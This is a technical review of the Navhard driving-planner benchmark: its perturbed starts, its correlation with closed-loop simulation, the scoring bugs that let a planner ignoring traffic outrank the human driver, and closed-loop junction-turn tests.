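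This advantage may be large enough to put PDM-Closed at the top of the leaderboard. If its progress subscore were 87.4 in both stages and nothing else changed, its total would be about 52 by a rough calculation from its average subscores, below DrivoR's 54.5. Its weaknesses are in comfort. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks had overlooked how harshly it drives, and it passes the extended-comfort check, which tests whether plans from neighbouring moments agree, only about a third of the time.

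### Are the rendered images to blame?

All views in Stage 2 are rendered, so a planner might do worse there because the images are poor. To check this, Cao and colleagues replaced the real Stage 1 views with rendered copies. LTF's planning score fell by only 1.3 points with the copies, but by another 16.8 on the Stage 2 views. The overlap between LTF's internal map and the true one fell by 8.4 points with the copies and hardly changed further on the Stage 2 views. Cao and colleagues conclude that LTF does worse in Stage 2 mainly because it is sensitive to leaving the human driver's path, and less because of poor images.

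The map overlap is weaker support for this conclusion than it looks. If it can fall by 8.4 points with almost no effect on planning, it doesn't measure what the planner needs from the images. Similar overlap scores on the two rendered sets can't rule out that the Stage 2 images lack something the planner needs. The overlap also leaves out lane markings, even though LTF's largest loss is in lane keeping. A view from two metres to the side could show the road surface correctly but blur the line the car should follow.

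PDM-Closed provides better evidence for their view because it uses no images, so rendering can't affect it. Its lane-keeping subscore falls by 25.1 points between the stages, about half as much as LTF's, and its drivable-area subscore falls by 8.2 points, almost as much as LTF's 9.3. Stage 2 is therefore harder even for a planner that knows exactly where the lane is. LTF's extra losses could come from poor planning, failure to recognize the road, or both.

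### How much of the gap is recovery?

Even if the images are good enough, the gap between the stages doesn't measure recovery alone, because Stage 2 also takes place four seconds later. For example, the constant-velocity car never changes direction, so it can't recover from an error. Yet it stays in the drivable area in 42.8% of Stage 1 plans and 59.1% of Stage 2 plans, and its driving-direction subscore also improves.

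A likely reason is that many Navhard scenes involve turns. At the start of Stage 1, the road is about to bend, and a car that goes straight leaves it. Four seconds later the human driver has often finished the turn, and the Stage 2 starts around that point face along a straighter road. Cao and colleagues also removed all Stage 2 starts outside the drivable area, so a planner that drove off the road in Stage 1 begins Stage 2 back on it.

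The same thing happened with a trained planner. Before Zhang and colleagues applied ViRA, their RAP variant scored higher in Stage 2 than in Stage 1 for collisions (89.4 to 90.6), drivable area (71.8 to 77.6) and driving direction (82.3 to 85.6), but its lane-keeping subscore fell from 85.8 to 50.8. If the later moment is easier in some respects, the gap between the stages understates the effect of the perturbed starts on those subscores, though it overstates the effect in scenes where heavier traffic or a harder junction lies ahead. The human-reference filter also distorts the comparison if it removes penalties for failures only in Stage 1.

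Comparing different starts within Stage 2 isolates recovery. Starts in the same row across the road share the same moment, road and rendering method, so their scores differ mostly because of the offset. For example, a planner might score 62 in Stage 1, 55 from Stage 2 starts on the human driver's line and 40 from starts 1.5 metres to the side. Of the 22-point drop, 7 points would come from the later moment, the rendering and the scoring rules, and 15 from the offset. The published stage tables average over all offsets, so they can't show this split.

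A fair comparison would take small and large offsets from the same scenes, because large offsets pass the rule checks mainly on wide roads, where mistakes matter less. It would also count every start equally, since Navhard's usual weights for the starts differ between planners. Grouping the starts by heading would also help, because a car pointing back towards its lane is easier to recover than one pointing away. The rendered starts already exist, so none of this needs new images. Running PDM-Closed on the same starts would show how much harder a larger offset makes the driving itself. If a camera-based planner lost more than PDM-Closed as the offset grew, the extra loss would come from how it interprets the images or how it plans from them.

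The closed-loop study *AETHER* varied the offset in this way for the planner UniAD. The loss it measured can't be converted into Navhard points, because the study's offsets extend a metre beyond Navhard's largest and UniAD could replan as it drove.

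## Does the Navhard score predict closed-loop driving?

The main evidence that the Navhard score predicts closed-loop driving comes from Cao and colleagues, who ran 83 planners through both pseudo-simulation and closed-loop drives in nuPlan. Planners that did well in one test usually did well in the other, with a correlation of 0.89. But none of these planners used cameras, and most were much weaker or simpler than those now competing on Navhard. The result is therefore good evidence for pseudo-simulation as a method, but weaker evidence that the Navhard leaderboard ranks current planners by how well they would drive in closed loop.

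### Eighty-three planners in nuPlan

Each planner drove each of 244 nuPlan scenes for eight seconds, replanning ten times per second among cars that reacted to it. It also took the two-stage test on the same scenes, with 4,164 perturbed starts. The test's two four-second stages are meant to approximate the eight-second drive.

The paper's text lists 86 planners, but the caption of the results figure gives a total of 83. Both totals include 46 learned planners (22 versions of PlanCNN and 24 of Urban Driver). The text lists 40 rule-based planners (10 that follow a simple constant motion, 15 versions of IDM and 15 of PDM-Closed), while the caption gives 37. A difference of three planners is too small to change the result much unless their scores were extreme.

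Cao and colleagues used Pearson's $r$ to measure how well each score agreed with closed-loop driving. It is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The two-stage score reached $r = 0.89$. Scoring only one plan from the real view, over four or eight seconds, gave 0.83. The eight-second plan did no better than the four-second one, so the gain seems to come from the second stage and not just from covering more time. Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with closed-loop driving.

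The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight line accounts for, about 0.8 with two stages and 0.7 with one. The typical prediction error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the closed-loop scores. If that standard deviation were 20 points, the typical error would be about 9 points with two stages and 11 with one. The perturbed starts improve the prediction, but Stage 1 alone provides most of the predictive power.

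Although the two scores are highly correlated, pseudo-simulation scores are typically lower than closed-loop scores. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of failures that the perturbed starts expose. A planner that scores 50 on Navhard may well score higher in closed loop.

### Which design choices matter

Cao and colleagues used the same comparison to choose how to combine the scores. They tried several widths for the weighting that favours starts near the planner's Stage 1 endpoint. Narrow weightings correlated best with closed-loop driving, especially at variances of 0.05 and 0.1. Plain averages over all starts, or over a fixed number of the nearest starts, correlated less well. These results support the narrow weighting that Navhard uses.

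Multiplying the stage scores did better than averaging them, both in $r$ and in rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners. It also did better than a mixed rule that multiplied the penalties for collisions and similar failures and averaged the rest.

They then thinned the starts, at random or by other methods, to see how many the test needs. With a quarter of the starts, about three or four per scene, the correlation was still above 0.85. A test would take only four or five planner calls per scene. But 0.85 is not far above the one-stage test's 0.83, so the thinned version may lose much of what the second stage adds.

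The final settings were chosen because they gave high correlations for these planners in these scenes, so the correlation of 0.89 is probably a little too high for new planners. The 83 planners are also variants of only five designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated planners would.

### What the comparison leaves out

All the planners were privileged and did not use the rendered images, so the comparison tests only the choice of starts, the simulated traffic and the scoring. The LTF experiment suggested that rendering does little harm to planning, but it did not compare the planner's scores with closed-loop drives. For a camera-based planner, the argument that Navhard predicts closed-loop driving therefore depends on both experiments' findings being true.

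The validation also used a shortened score. Cao and colleagues left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan does not support them in closed loop. Without the lane-keeping check, a planner could drive parallel to its lane for the whole test and lose no points, as long as it stayed safe and made progress. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that Navhard predicts whether a planner will return to its lane.

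The Navhard score is compared with results from a simulator that shares assumptions with the test. In both, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which may favour rule-based planners, so some of the agreement could come from the shared traffic model. The simulated drives also last only eight seconds, so neither test would reveal an error that takes half a minute to carry the car out of its lane.

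Finally, the correlation uses only each planner's average score on each test. These averages can correlate strongly even if a planner fails different scenes in the two tests. Finding out whether a failure from one perturbed start would also happen in a closed-loop drive of that scene requires comparing the results scene by scene.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

The 83 planners range from cars that simply keep moving as they were to PDM-Closed, one of the strongest planners in nuPlan. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a rough test can tell very weak planners from strong ones. Six invented planners show how this can hide a wrong order at the top:

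| Planner | Pseudo-simulation | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 |
| B | 25 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 45 |
| D | 54 | 66 |
| E | 56 | 63 |
| F | 58 | 60 |

Pearson's $r$ for all six planners is 0.99, even though the top three are in reverse order in closed loop. F scores highest in pseudo-simulation but lowest of the three in closed loop. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.77, because it ignores the size of the large gaps between A, B and C.

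The same point applies to $r = 0.89$. Suppose again that closed-loop scores have a spread of 20 points, and that the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. If two planners' predicted scores differ by 20 points, the one with the higher predicted score is better about 94% of the time. If they differ by 2 points, that falls to 56%, barely better than chance. Many neighbouring entries on the Navhard leaderboard are about that close.

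### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published scores for eight camera-based planners on the first version of NAVSIM, which has no perturbed starts, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

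| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
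| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.90. They disagree on the order of three of the 28 pairs of planners, and all three pairs are among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores. Within that group the rank correlation is only 0.6, as in the invented example above. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs in CARLA.

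Progress predicted the driving score better than any other subscore, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collisions. The lower correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less, because the eight collision subscores lie within 1.7 points of one another and so barely separate the planners, while progress varies by 12.6 points. Collision subscores could be more predictive on Navhard's perturbed starts, where they differ by many points.

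SafeDrive is the clearest outlier, with the best collision subscore but fifth place on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, which they say leads to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. The version of the Bench2Drive rules Wang and colleagues use for this comparison also reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the driving score for it.

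Five planners in the wider collection have both an EPDMS and a Bench2Drive driving score. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.4, because SafeDrive is second on EPDMS and last on Bench2Drive. Five planners are too few for a conclusion. Their EPDMS values, between 85.8 and 90.1, are also far above any Navhard score in the leaderboard table, so they must come from easier scenes.

How well a score predicts closed-loop driving may depend on how similar the planners are. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well as planners in one family were made larger, but not across different designs. A score could therefore be a good guide for enlarging one planner but a poor one for choosing between unrelated planners.

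*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, training five privileged planners for both benchmarks. Their order was the same on both:

| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 87.9 | 64.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 87.5 | 58.8 |
| InstructDriver | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| BEV-RGB | 76.7 | 51.1 |
| BEV-Mask | 64.1 | 41.3 |

The match holds over a wide range of scores, but it breaks down when a camera-based planner joins the list. UniAD scores 83.4 on NAVSIM, almost six points more than InstructDriver, yet only 38.7 on Bench2Drive, which is 18 points less. (Wang and colleagues list a higher driving score for UniAD, 45.8, but that is still below InstructDriver's.)

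Small improvements in the NAVSIM score did not always bring a better driving score either. When PLUTO received front-camera images in addition to its usual inputs, its NAVSIM score rose by 1.6 points but its driving score fell by 2.1. Part of the reason may be that NAVSIM uses real images, while CARLA's are computer-generated.

### Planners trained on their own mistakes

The November 2026 paper *Lao Siji* tested planners in three simulators built from real recordings. It compared the results with EPDMS on navtest, again without perturbed starts:

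| Planner | EPDMS, navtest | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

Lao Siji and py123d_garage rank only fourth and fifth on EPDMS, but they lead by a wide margin on AlpaSim and take the first two places on Odyssey. They are the only two planners that had further training in closed loop, which was done in AlpaSim. The paper gives no rank correlation because it would not be fair with only six planners, two of them trained in one of the simulators.

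Without those two, the other four planners rank in the same order on EPDMS, HUGSIM and Odyssey, but not on AlpaSim. With only four planners, the match could be luck, but it suggests that the open-loop score misses mainly the improvement from closed-loop training. A good test with perturbed starts should detect that improvement. *Lao Siji* reports no Navhard scores, so it is unknown whether the two closed-loop-trained planners would rank highest on Navhard.

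DrivoR allows one comparison between Navhard and closed-loop driving. It was the best camera-based planner on Navhard in March 2026, but in AlpaSim it scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes, 140 of them because it left the road or the route. This is weak evidence against Navhard as a predictor, because AlpaSim's scenes and cameras differ from those DrivoR was trained on. *Lao Siji* makes the same point about all the planners that had no training in the simulator. The released version of DrivoR may also differ from the one on the leaderboard.

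Closed-loop results depend on more than the planner. Lao Siji scored 0.785 on AlpaSim when its plans went directly to the simulator's controller, and the car spun in 32 scenes. With an added program that adjusted the speed along each planned path, including for cars ahead, it scored 0.908 and the car never spun. Because the planner was the same both times, a test of its plans alone could not have predicted both results.

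### Changed images or the wrong goal?

A planner can do worse in closed loop because it sees unfamiliar images or because it was trained for the wrong task. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by taking planners trained in open loop and running them in the MetaDrive simulator. *BridgeSim* also lets researchers vary how often a planner replans and how long it drives.

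*BridgeSim* calls the first cause observational domain shift and the second objective mismatch. According to the paper, adapting the planners to the new images recovers most of the loss from domain shift. Objective mismatch accounts for most of the remaining gap, because training on recorded situations does not teach a planner how traffic will react to its actions. Yang and colleagues cite this result in their July 2026 survey as a reason to treat open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence only.

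In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained an existing planner further, first on human driving and then to maximise a score for complete trajectories. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop driving got worse. Its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The closed-loop driving was simulated by a network that generates the next camera images after each action.

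Their explanation is that the score covers the whole plan, but the car drives only the first part before the planner makes a new one. For example, a plan might have the car speed up by 0.2 metres per second in the first half second and slow down again in the next. This moves the endpoint by about 10 centimetres and hardly affects the score. If every plan does this and the planner replans every half second, the car never reaches the part where it slows down, and after ten seconds it is going 4 metres per second too fast.

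Zhu and colleagues then kept the recorded images but let the car's speed and motion follow from the planner's decisions. Training this way recovered the closed-loop gain, so the mismatch came mainly through the car's state, not the images. This agrees with *BridgeSim*, but the car stayed close to the recorded path in these short training drives, so updated images would have differed little from the recorded ones.

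Zhang and colleagues observed a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for planners that generate trajectories from random noise, even in photorealistic simulators. These planners learn to place points near the human path, but their plans may be physically implausible for the car to follow. Correcting the plans before they reached the controller improved closed-loop driving without changing how the planner was trained.

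Navhard deals with only part of this, because the planner cannot replan within a stage. A fault in the first half second of a plan occurs at most twice, and the rest of the plan can hide it. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that planners with high NAVSIM scores can still fail simple turns in closed loop.

### From simulation to real roads

Cao and colleagues don't show or claim that their score predicts how a real vehicle drives. The later comparisons don't show this either, because they all test the score against driving in simulators. Yang and colleagues list several planners that research groups have tried on real vehicles, but the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures differ too much to rank the results.

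The survey doesn't even show how Navhard scores relate to Bench2Drive scores. In its results table, two planners have Navhard scores, EponaV2 (52.0) and SpanVLA (40.1), and neither has a Bench2Drive score.

Researchers could test this more directly, without a real car, by running a dozen camera-based planners with similar Navhard scores in closed loop on the reconstructed streets that Navhard uses. Both tests would then share the same images, cameras and roads, so any disagreement between them would come mostly from replanning, longer drives and the scoring. Because the planners would be close in quality, the result would show whether Navhard can rank the best ones, which the 83-planner study could not show.

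## When is a Navhard score wrong or not comparable?

The best planners on Navhard score within a few points of one another, and a correction to the scoring code in September 2025 changed scores by about as much. Scores can also depend on the computer that calculates them, and papers use similar names for different tests.

### A filter that changed the checks but not the total

Navhard scores computed before 29 September 2025 could be wrong because of a fault in the human-reference filter. The filter gives a planner full marks for any check that the human driver failed, but until that date it changed only the individual checks, not the totals built from them. If the human driver passed a parked van on the wrong side of the road and a planner did the same, the filter raised the planner's driving-direction check from 0 to 1, and the results showed a pass. But the total still used the original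 0, so the planner scored zero for the scene. Dauner and colleagues record the correction in their repository's changelog.

Totals from before the correction are therefore close to planners' unfiltered scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, found this behaviour in the scoring code released with the planner GTRS-Dense. The code combines filtered checks with an unfiltered total. On navtest, the test split without perturbed starts, GTRS-Dense scores 86.6 without the filter and 90.0 with it.

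Other planners gained similar amounts. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored its planner with both versions of the code and reports 87.2 before the correction and 90.4 after it. It also lists increases from 86.7 to 90.1 for SparseDriveV2 and from 85.5 to 87.5 for DiffusionDriveV2.

Kirby and colleagues give Navhard scores from before and after the correction:

| Planner | Before | After | Gain |
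|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 36.9 | 39.6 | 2.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.7 | 45.0 | 3.3 |
| GTRS-Aug | 42.1 | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| DrivoR, without extra simulated data | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3.0 |
| ZTRS | 45.5 | 48.1 | 2.6 |

ZTRS has the same 18 subscores in both versions, nine for each stage, and only its total differs. The correction also reversed the order of the top two, with ZTRS going from 0.2 points ahead of DrivoR to 0.2 points behind.

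Kirby and colleagues conclude from DrivoR's move to first place that the human driver also made most of DrivoR's errors. The table doesn't support this, because both GTRS planners gained more than DrivoR did. It is safer to conclude that comparing one planner's new score with another's old score can produce a false three-point lead.

### How a car that ignores traffic beat the human driver

In August 2026, Wei and colleagues described a second fault, which depends on the software and hardware used for scoring. A planner outputs only positions and headings, but the controller also requires speeds. The fault begins where NAVSIM's code estimates these speeds by finding the starting speed and accelerations that best fit the planned poses. To do so, the code solves a system of 40 linear equations with a pseudoinverse, a standard method that gives an answer even when some of the equations nearly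 duplicate one another.

On the installation that Wei and colleagues audited, the scoring went wrong in four steps:

1. The pseudoinverse returned impossible speeds. In one example, the starting speed was −491 metres per second and the accelerations reached 306,000 metres per second squared. A newer installation solved the same equations and got 12.5 metres per second and at most 1.04 metres per second squared.
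2. The simulated car followed these speeds off the road. In a set of 32 scenes, the typical plan ended 20 metres away, but the simulated car ended 5 kilometres away after driving 32 kilometres.
3. The human driver's recorded path went through the same calculation, so the simulated human left the road too.
4. The human now failed the checks on drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping in almost every scene. The filter therefore gave the planner full marks for all three.

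To show the effect, Wei and colleagues built two simple planners that receive no information about other road users. One, called Ignore-All, drives straight ahead and speeds up towards 15 metres per second. The other follows the lanes of the route. The next table compares their navtest scores on the affected installation with their scores under a stable calculation, which takes the speeds of both the planner and the human reference directly from changes in position.

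| Planner | Affected installation | Stable calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Route follower that ignores traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

Ignore-All probably won because its simulated car strayed furthest from its plan, and a car far from the scene has little to collide with. The simulated human seldom hit anything, so the filter rarely removed collision failures and they still counted. Ignore-All's car strayed a median of 68 kilometres and failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 7 kilometres and 10.7% for the human's car and 4 kilometres and 16.7% for PDM-Closed's.

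The wrong ranking appeared only when the unstable calculation and the filter were used together. When Wei and colleagues switched off only the filter, the scores of Ignore-All, the human and PDM-Closed all fell to almost zero, which made the fault obvious. When they kept the filter and made the calculation stable, Ignore-All came last.

The same comparison on Navhard's 450 real Stage 1 views gave 81.8 for Ignore-All and 78.8 for the human on the affected installation. With two other methods of solving the equations, the human scored 62.8 and 66.1, about 20 points ahead of Ignore-All each time. The newer installation gave 12.5 for Ignore-All and 98.8 for the human. All three remedies put the human back ahead, but the human's score differs by up to 36 points between them, so a stable calculation can still be inaccurate.

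### Did the fault affect the Navhard leaderboard?

Wei and colleagues also scored a public set of plans on the full two-stage Navhard test. The plans scored 41.74 on the newer installation, matching the published 41.7, and 0 on the affected one. In a separate check on 512 rendered Stage 2 views, at least 99.8% of the simulated drives went astray on the affected installation and none did on the newer one.

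The zero probably comes from Stage 2, where there is no human drive and so the filter waives no penalties. If so, a team with an affected computer would get an obviously wrong Navhard score. On navtest, the same computer would produce a believable score in the seventies, so the error would be harder to notice.

The audit covers one combination of software and hardware. Wei and colleagues did not rank their planners on the full two-stage test, and they draw no conclusion about the official leaderboard. They can't tell how many published scores the fault affected, because papers rarely list the numerical software they used. The leaderboard's own server scores every uploaded plan, so its entries should at least share one installation. Scores that research groups calculate themselves may come from different installations.

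The processor matters as well as the software versions. Guo and colleagues ran the audit's software versions on an older Intel processor and scored the human driver in all 103,288 scenes of NAVSIM's training split. The pseudoinverse and the two alternative methods gave identical results, and no simulated car strayed more than 5.6 metres from its path.

On a newer Intel processor, however, the same code failed to reproduce the published training labels for GTRS-Dense in any of 4,992 scenes. The difference came from OpenBLAS, a matrix calculation library that uses different routines on different processors. When Guo and colleagues made OpenBLAS use the older processor's routines, the labels matched in all but one scene.

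NAVSIM users had reported such problems since October 2024. One user traced the wrong scores to the pseudoinverse, and another solved the problem by switching computers. In September 2025, a maintainer asked whether two of the reports had the same cause, but a year later nobody had answered in the discussion.

### What the filter forgives when the calculation works

Guo and colleagues also studied how the filter affects training when it works normally. GTRS-Dense chooses among 16,384 standard trajectories by predicting how each would do on the individual checks. Its training labels come from NAVSIM's scoring rules, including the filter. If the human driver failed lane keeping in a scene, the labels mark all 16,384 trajectories as passing that check. The 2025 correction did not change these labels, because it affects only how the totals are calculated.

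The filter changed labels in 12.2% of the training scenes. In 10.9% of scenes, it erased a difference between good and bad trajectories that training would otherwise have used. Most cases involved lane keeping, where the filter changed all 14,391 failing trajectories in a typical affected scene to passes.

Only 9% of the forgiven trajectories stayed within half a metre of the human's path. The human drivers typically strayed up to 1.4 metres from the lane centre in these scenes, while the forgiven trajectories strayed up to 6.1 metres. So the filter often excuses a planner for a different and larger error than the human's. This does less harm to training than it might, because about two-thirds of the forgiven trajectories also left the drivable area and kept their failing label for that.

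GTRS-Dense did learn less about lane keeping in such scenes. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranks a passing trajectory above a failing one, where 50% is chance. The typical rate was 98% in test scenes where the human had passed lane keeping and 71% in comparable scenes where the human had failed.

They then trained the planner for another 300 steps, one version with the published labels and another with the labels from before the filter. They repeated this three times with different random seeds. In test scenes where the human had failed a check, the unfiltered labels raised lane keeping, measured without the filter, by 2.5 to 3.5 points. But they lowered extended comfort, which measures the agreement between plans from neighbouring moments, by 6.3 to 7.6 points. The total score did not clearly differ. A third version left the forgiven labels out of training, and its lane keeping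 improved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over all scenes.

These were short additional runs on a planner already trained with filtered labels, so training from scratch could have a larger effect. Guo and colleagues did not test the retrained planners on Navhard, but the result is still relevant to the benchmark because lane keeping is its most direct check of recovery.

The filter may also exaggerate how much lane keeping worsens between Navhard's two stages. On navtest, it raises GTRS-Dense's lane-keeping subscore from 85.8 to 96.5. If it raises the Stage 1 subscore by as much and has no effect in Stage 2, about ten points of the fall between the stages come from the scoring rule. But the filter may not have this effect on Navhard, because on Wei and colleagues' newer installation the human driver failed none of the checks on drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping in the 450 Stage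 1 views. The filter would then change little in Stage 1, except through other checks such as traffic lights. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly three points that planners gained on Navhard from the 2025 correction, unless those other checks account for most of the gain.

### Why keep the filter?

The filter protects planners from penalties for sensible manoeuvres and for mistakes in the data. Without it, some scenes would also be useless for comparing planners. In 1,179 of the training scenes that Guo and colleagues examined, all 16,384 trajectories would get a total score of zero.

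The problem is clearest in the traffic-light check, which the human and every one of the standard trajectories failed in 1,057 scenes. The standard set is large, so it probably includes some trajectories in which the car stops or barely moves. If even those fail, the label for the light may be wrong or the car may already have been past the stop line, and in either case no planner could have passed.

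Wei and colleagues also defend the filter, pointing out that strict scoring can give the human driver and PDM-Closed a zero. But Guo and colleagues note that the near-zero scores in Wei and colleagues' experiment came from the unstable calculation. The training scenes with no passing trajectory are better evidence for the filter.

A narrower filter might keep most of the benefit. It could waive the penalty only if the planner's path stayed close to the human's, or leave the check out of the score instead of giving full marks for it. Until someone tests such a rule, publishing each score with and without the filter would show how much the filter changes it.

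### Which test does the score come from?

CLOVER has four published NAVSIM scores. It scores 94.5 on navtest with the first version's scoring rules, 87.2 on navtest with EPDMS before the 2025 correction, 90.4 after that correction, and 48.3 on Navhard, the only score of the four that involves perturbed starts.

A score labelled "NAVSIM v2" may come from either navtest or Navhard. Zhang and colleagues use the name for both, since they score both with EPDMS. Dauner and colleagues' repository links the version 2 leaderboard to Navhard and the version 1 leaderboard to navtest. A navtest score labelled "NAVSIM v2" therefore uses the newer scoring rules but is not evidence about recovery.

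Even EPDMS scores on the same split may not be comparable. On navtest, Zhang and colleagues report a progress score of 97.8 for the human driver, while the SimWAM paper reports 87.4. The planner DiffusionDrive's progress score rises from 87.5 to 98.2 when Zhang and colleagues apply their training method, ViRA. They don't explain the jump, which may come partly from a different way of measuring progress.

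Because of the weight EPDMS gives to progress, a 10.7-point rise in progress adds about 3 points to the total, a large part of the 7.4 points that DiffusionDrive gained. The same question affects their best planner, ViRA-Diffusion. It leads the next planner on navtest by 1.9 points, and its advantage in progress alone is worth about 2.4 points.

Papers also disagree about the size of Navhard. Wei and colleagues count 450 real views, as do Cao and colleagues when describing the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues give 244 real views and 4,164 rendered ones, and say they follow the setup of SimScale, another planner on the leaderboard. The subset that Cao and colleagues used for their comparison with nuPlan has the same numbers.

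Zhang and colleagues might just have quoted the wrong numbers. But if they tested their own planners on the subset, their comparison with PDM-Closed may mix two tests, because the 56.6 they list for PDM-Closed matches its leaderboard score. Random error would also be about a third larger with 244 views instead of 450.

The rules and data have also changed. In April 2025, Dauner and colleagues corrected data files for Navhard and asked teams to download them again. Guo and colleagues found that NAVSIM 2.0 applied the driving-direction check at junctions but GTRS's code doesn't, and leaving it out can only raise a planner's score.

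### Tuning on scenes from the test

Kirby and colleagues tuned DrivoR on a practice split of seven scenes that overlaps with Navhard. They disclose this and report that the benchmark's organisers approved it. The organisers' challenge rules forbid training on the practice split, but Kirby and colleagues used it only to choose settings (validation). They used it to decide to train for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 25, and to set how much weight DrivoR gives each predicted subscore when it selects a plan.

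The direct effect on DrivoR's score is probably small. If all seven practice scenes were among Navhard's 225 scene groups and the tuning raised the score of each by 20 points, the total would rise by about 0.6. The settings may also suit rendered views from perturbed starts in general, which would help DrivoR throughout Navhard. That would be a real improvement on this kind of test, but it would give DrivoR an advantage over planners whose teams didn't tune on such views. DrivoR leads SimScale by so little that this advantage could affect which one scores higher.

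### What to ask for beside a score

A reader who wants to compare two Navhard scores should look for these details:

- the split, the number of real and rendered views, and the separate results for Stage 1 and Stage 2
- the exact version of the scoring code, and whether it includes the correction of 29 September 2025
- whether the leaderboard's server or the research group calculated the score, and in the second case the processor and the versions of NumPy, SciPy and OpenBLAS
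- the greatest distance between the planned path and the simulated one, which should be metres and not kilometres
- how often the filter turned a failure into a pass, and the total without it
- which scenes the group used to choose its settings
- scores for a planner that ignores traffic and for a known planner, from the same installation

A group can easily test its whole setup by scoring two planners with known results. A planner that keeps the car's speed and direction constant should score about 11.4 on Navhard, and PDM-Closed should score about 56.6. If the group's results for these two are clearly different, its score for a new planner isn't comparable with the leaderboard.

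## What happens when a car is pushed off its line in closed loop?

On straight roads in closed-loop simulation, most current planners bring a displaced car back to its line. But inside a junction, a heading error of a few degrees can make them fail a turn they otherwise complete. The main evidence comes from LaWanle, a November 2026 benchmark in which Gao and colleagues tested seven planners on 269 ordinary turns.

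### 269 turns in three simulators

The turns come from three simulators that reconstruct streets from real recordings: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. Each is a roughly right-angle turn at a crossroads or T-junction, and the human driver in the recording completed it.

Gao and colleagues score the turns separately because the simulators' overall scores hide differences in how well planners turn. The HUGSIM score, for example, depends heavily on how a planner handles scripted traffic. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA completes 68% of the turns and py123d_garage only 51%.

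Scoring starts 20 metres before the junction and ends 5 metres after it. A planner fails if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. It does not fail for crossing lane markings or running a red light. If a turn ends for an unrelated reason, such as a collision that another vehicle caused, it counts as neither a success nor a failure.

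The table gives the percentage of turns completed. Lao Siji is the group's own planner, and Alpamayo 1.5 is an NVIDIA planner that writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan.

| Planner | EPDMS, navtest | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
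| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| UniAD | none | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The human drive is a replay that can't react to traffic, and all its failures on HUGSIM are collisions with vehicles the simulator inserted.

### Why the same planners turn well on NAVSIM

WA-JEPA, DrivoR, AutoVLA and py123d_garage complete between 9% and 68% of the turns in these simulators. On NAVSIM, they succeed on 86% to 95% of turns, even though the criterion for success is stricter. For the NAVSIM test, Gao and colleagues used the 2,406 navtest views in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. To succeed, a plan had to turn in the same direction as the human, at least half as far, and pass the checks on collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights.

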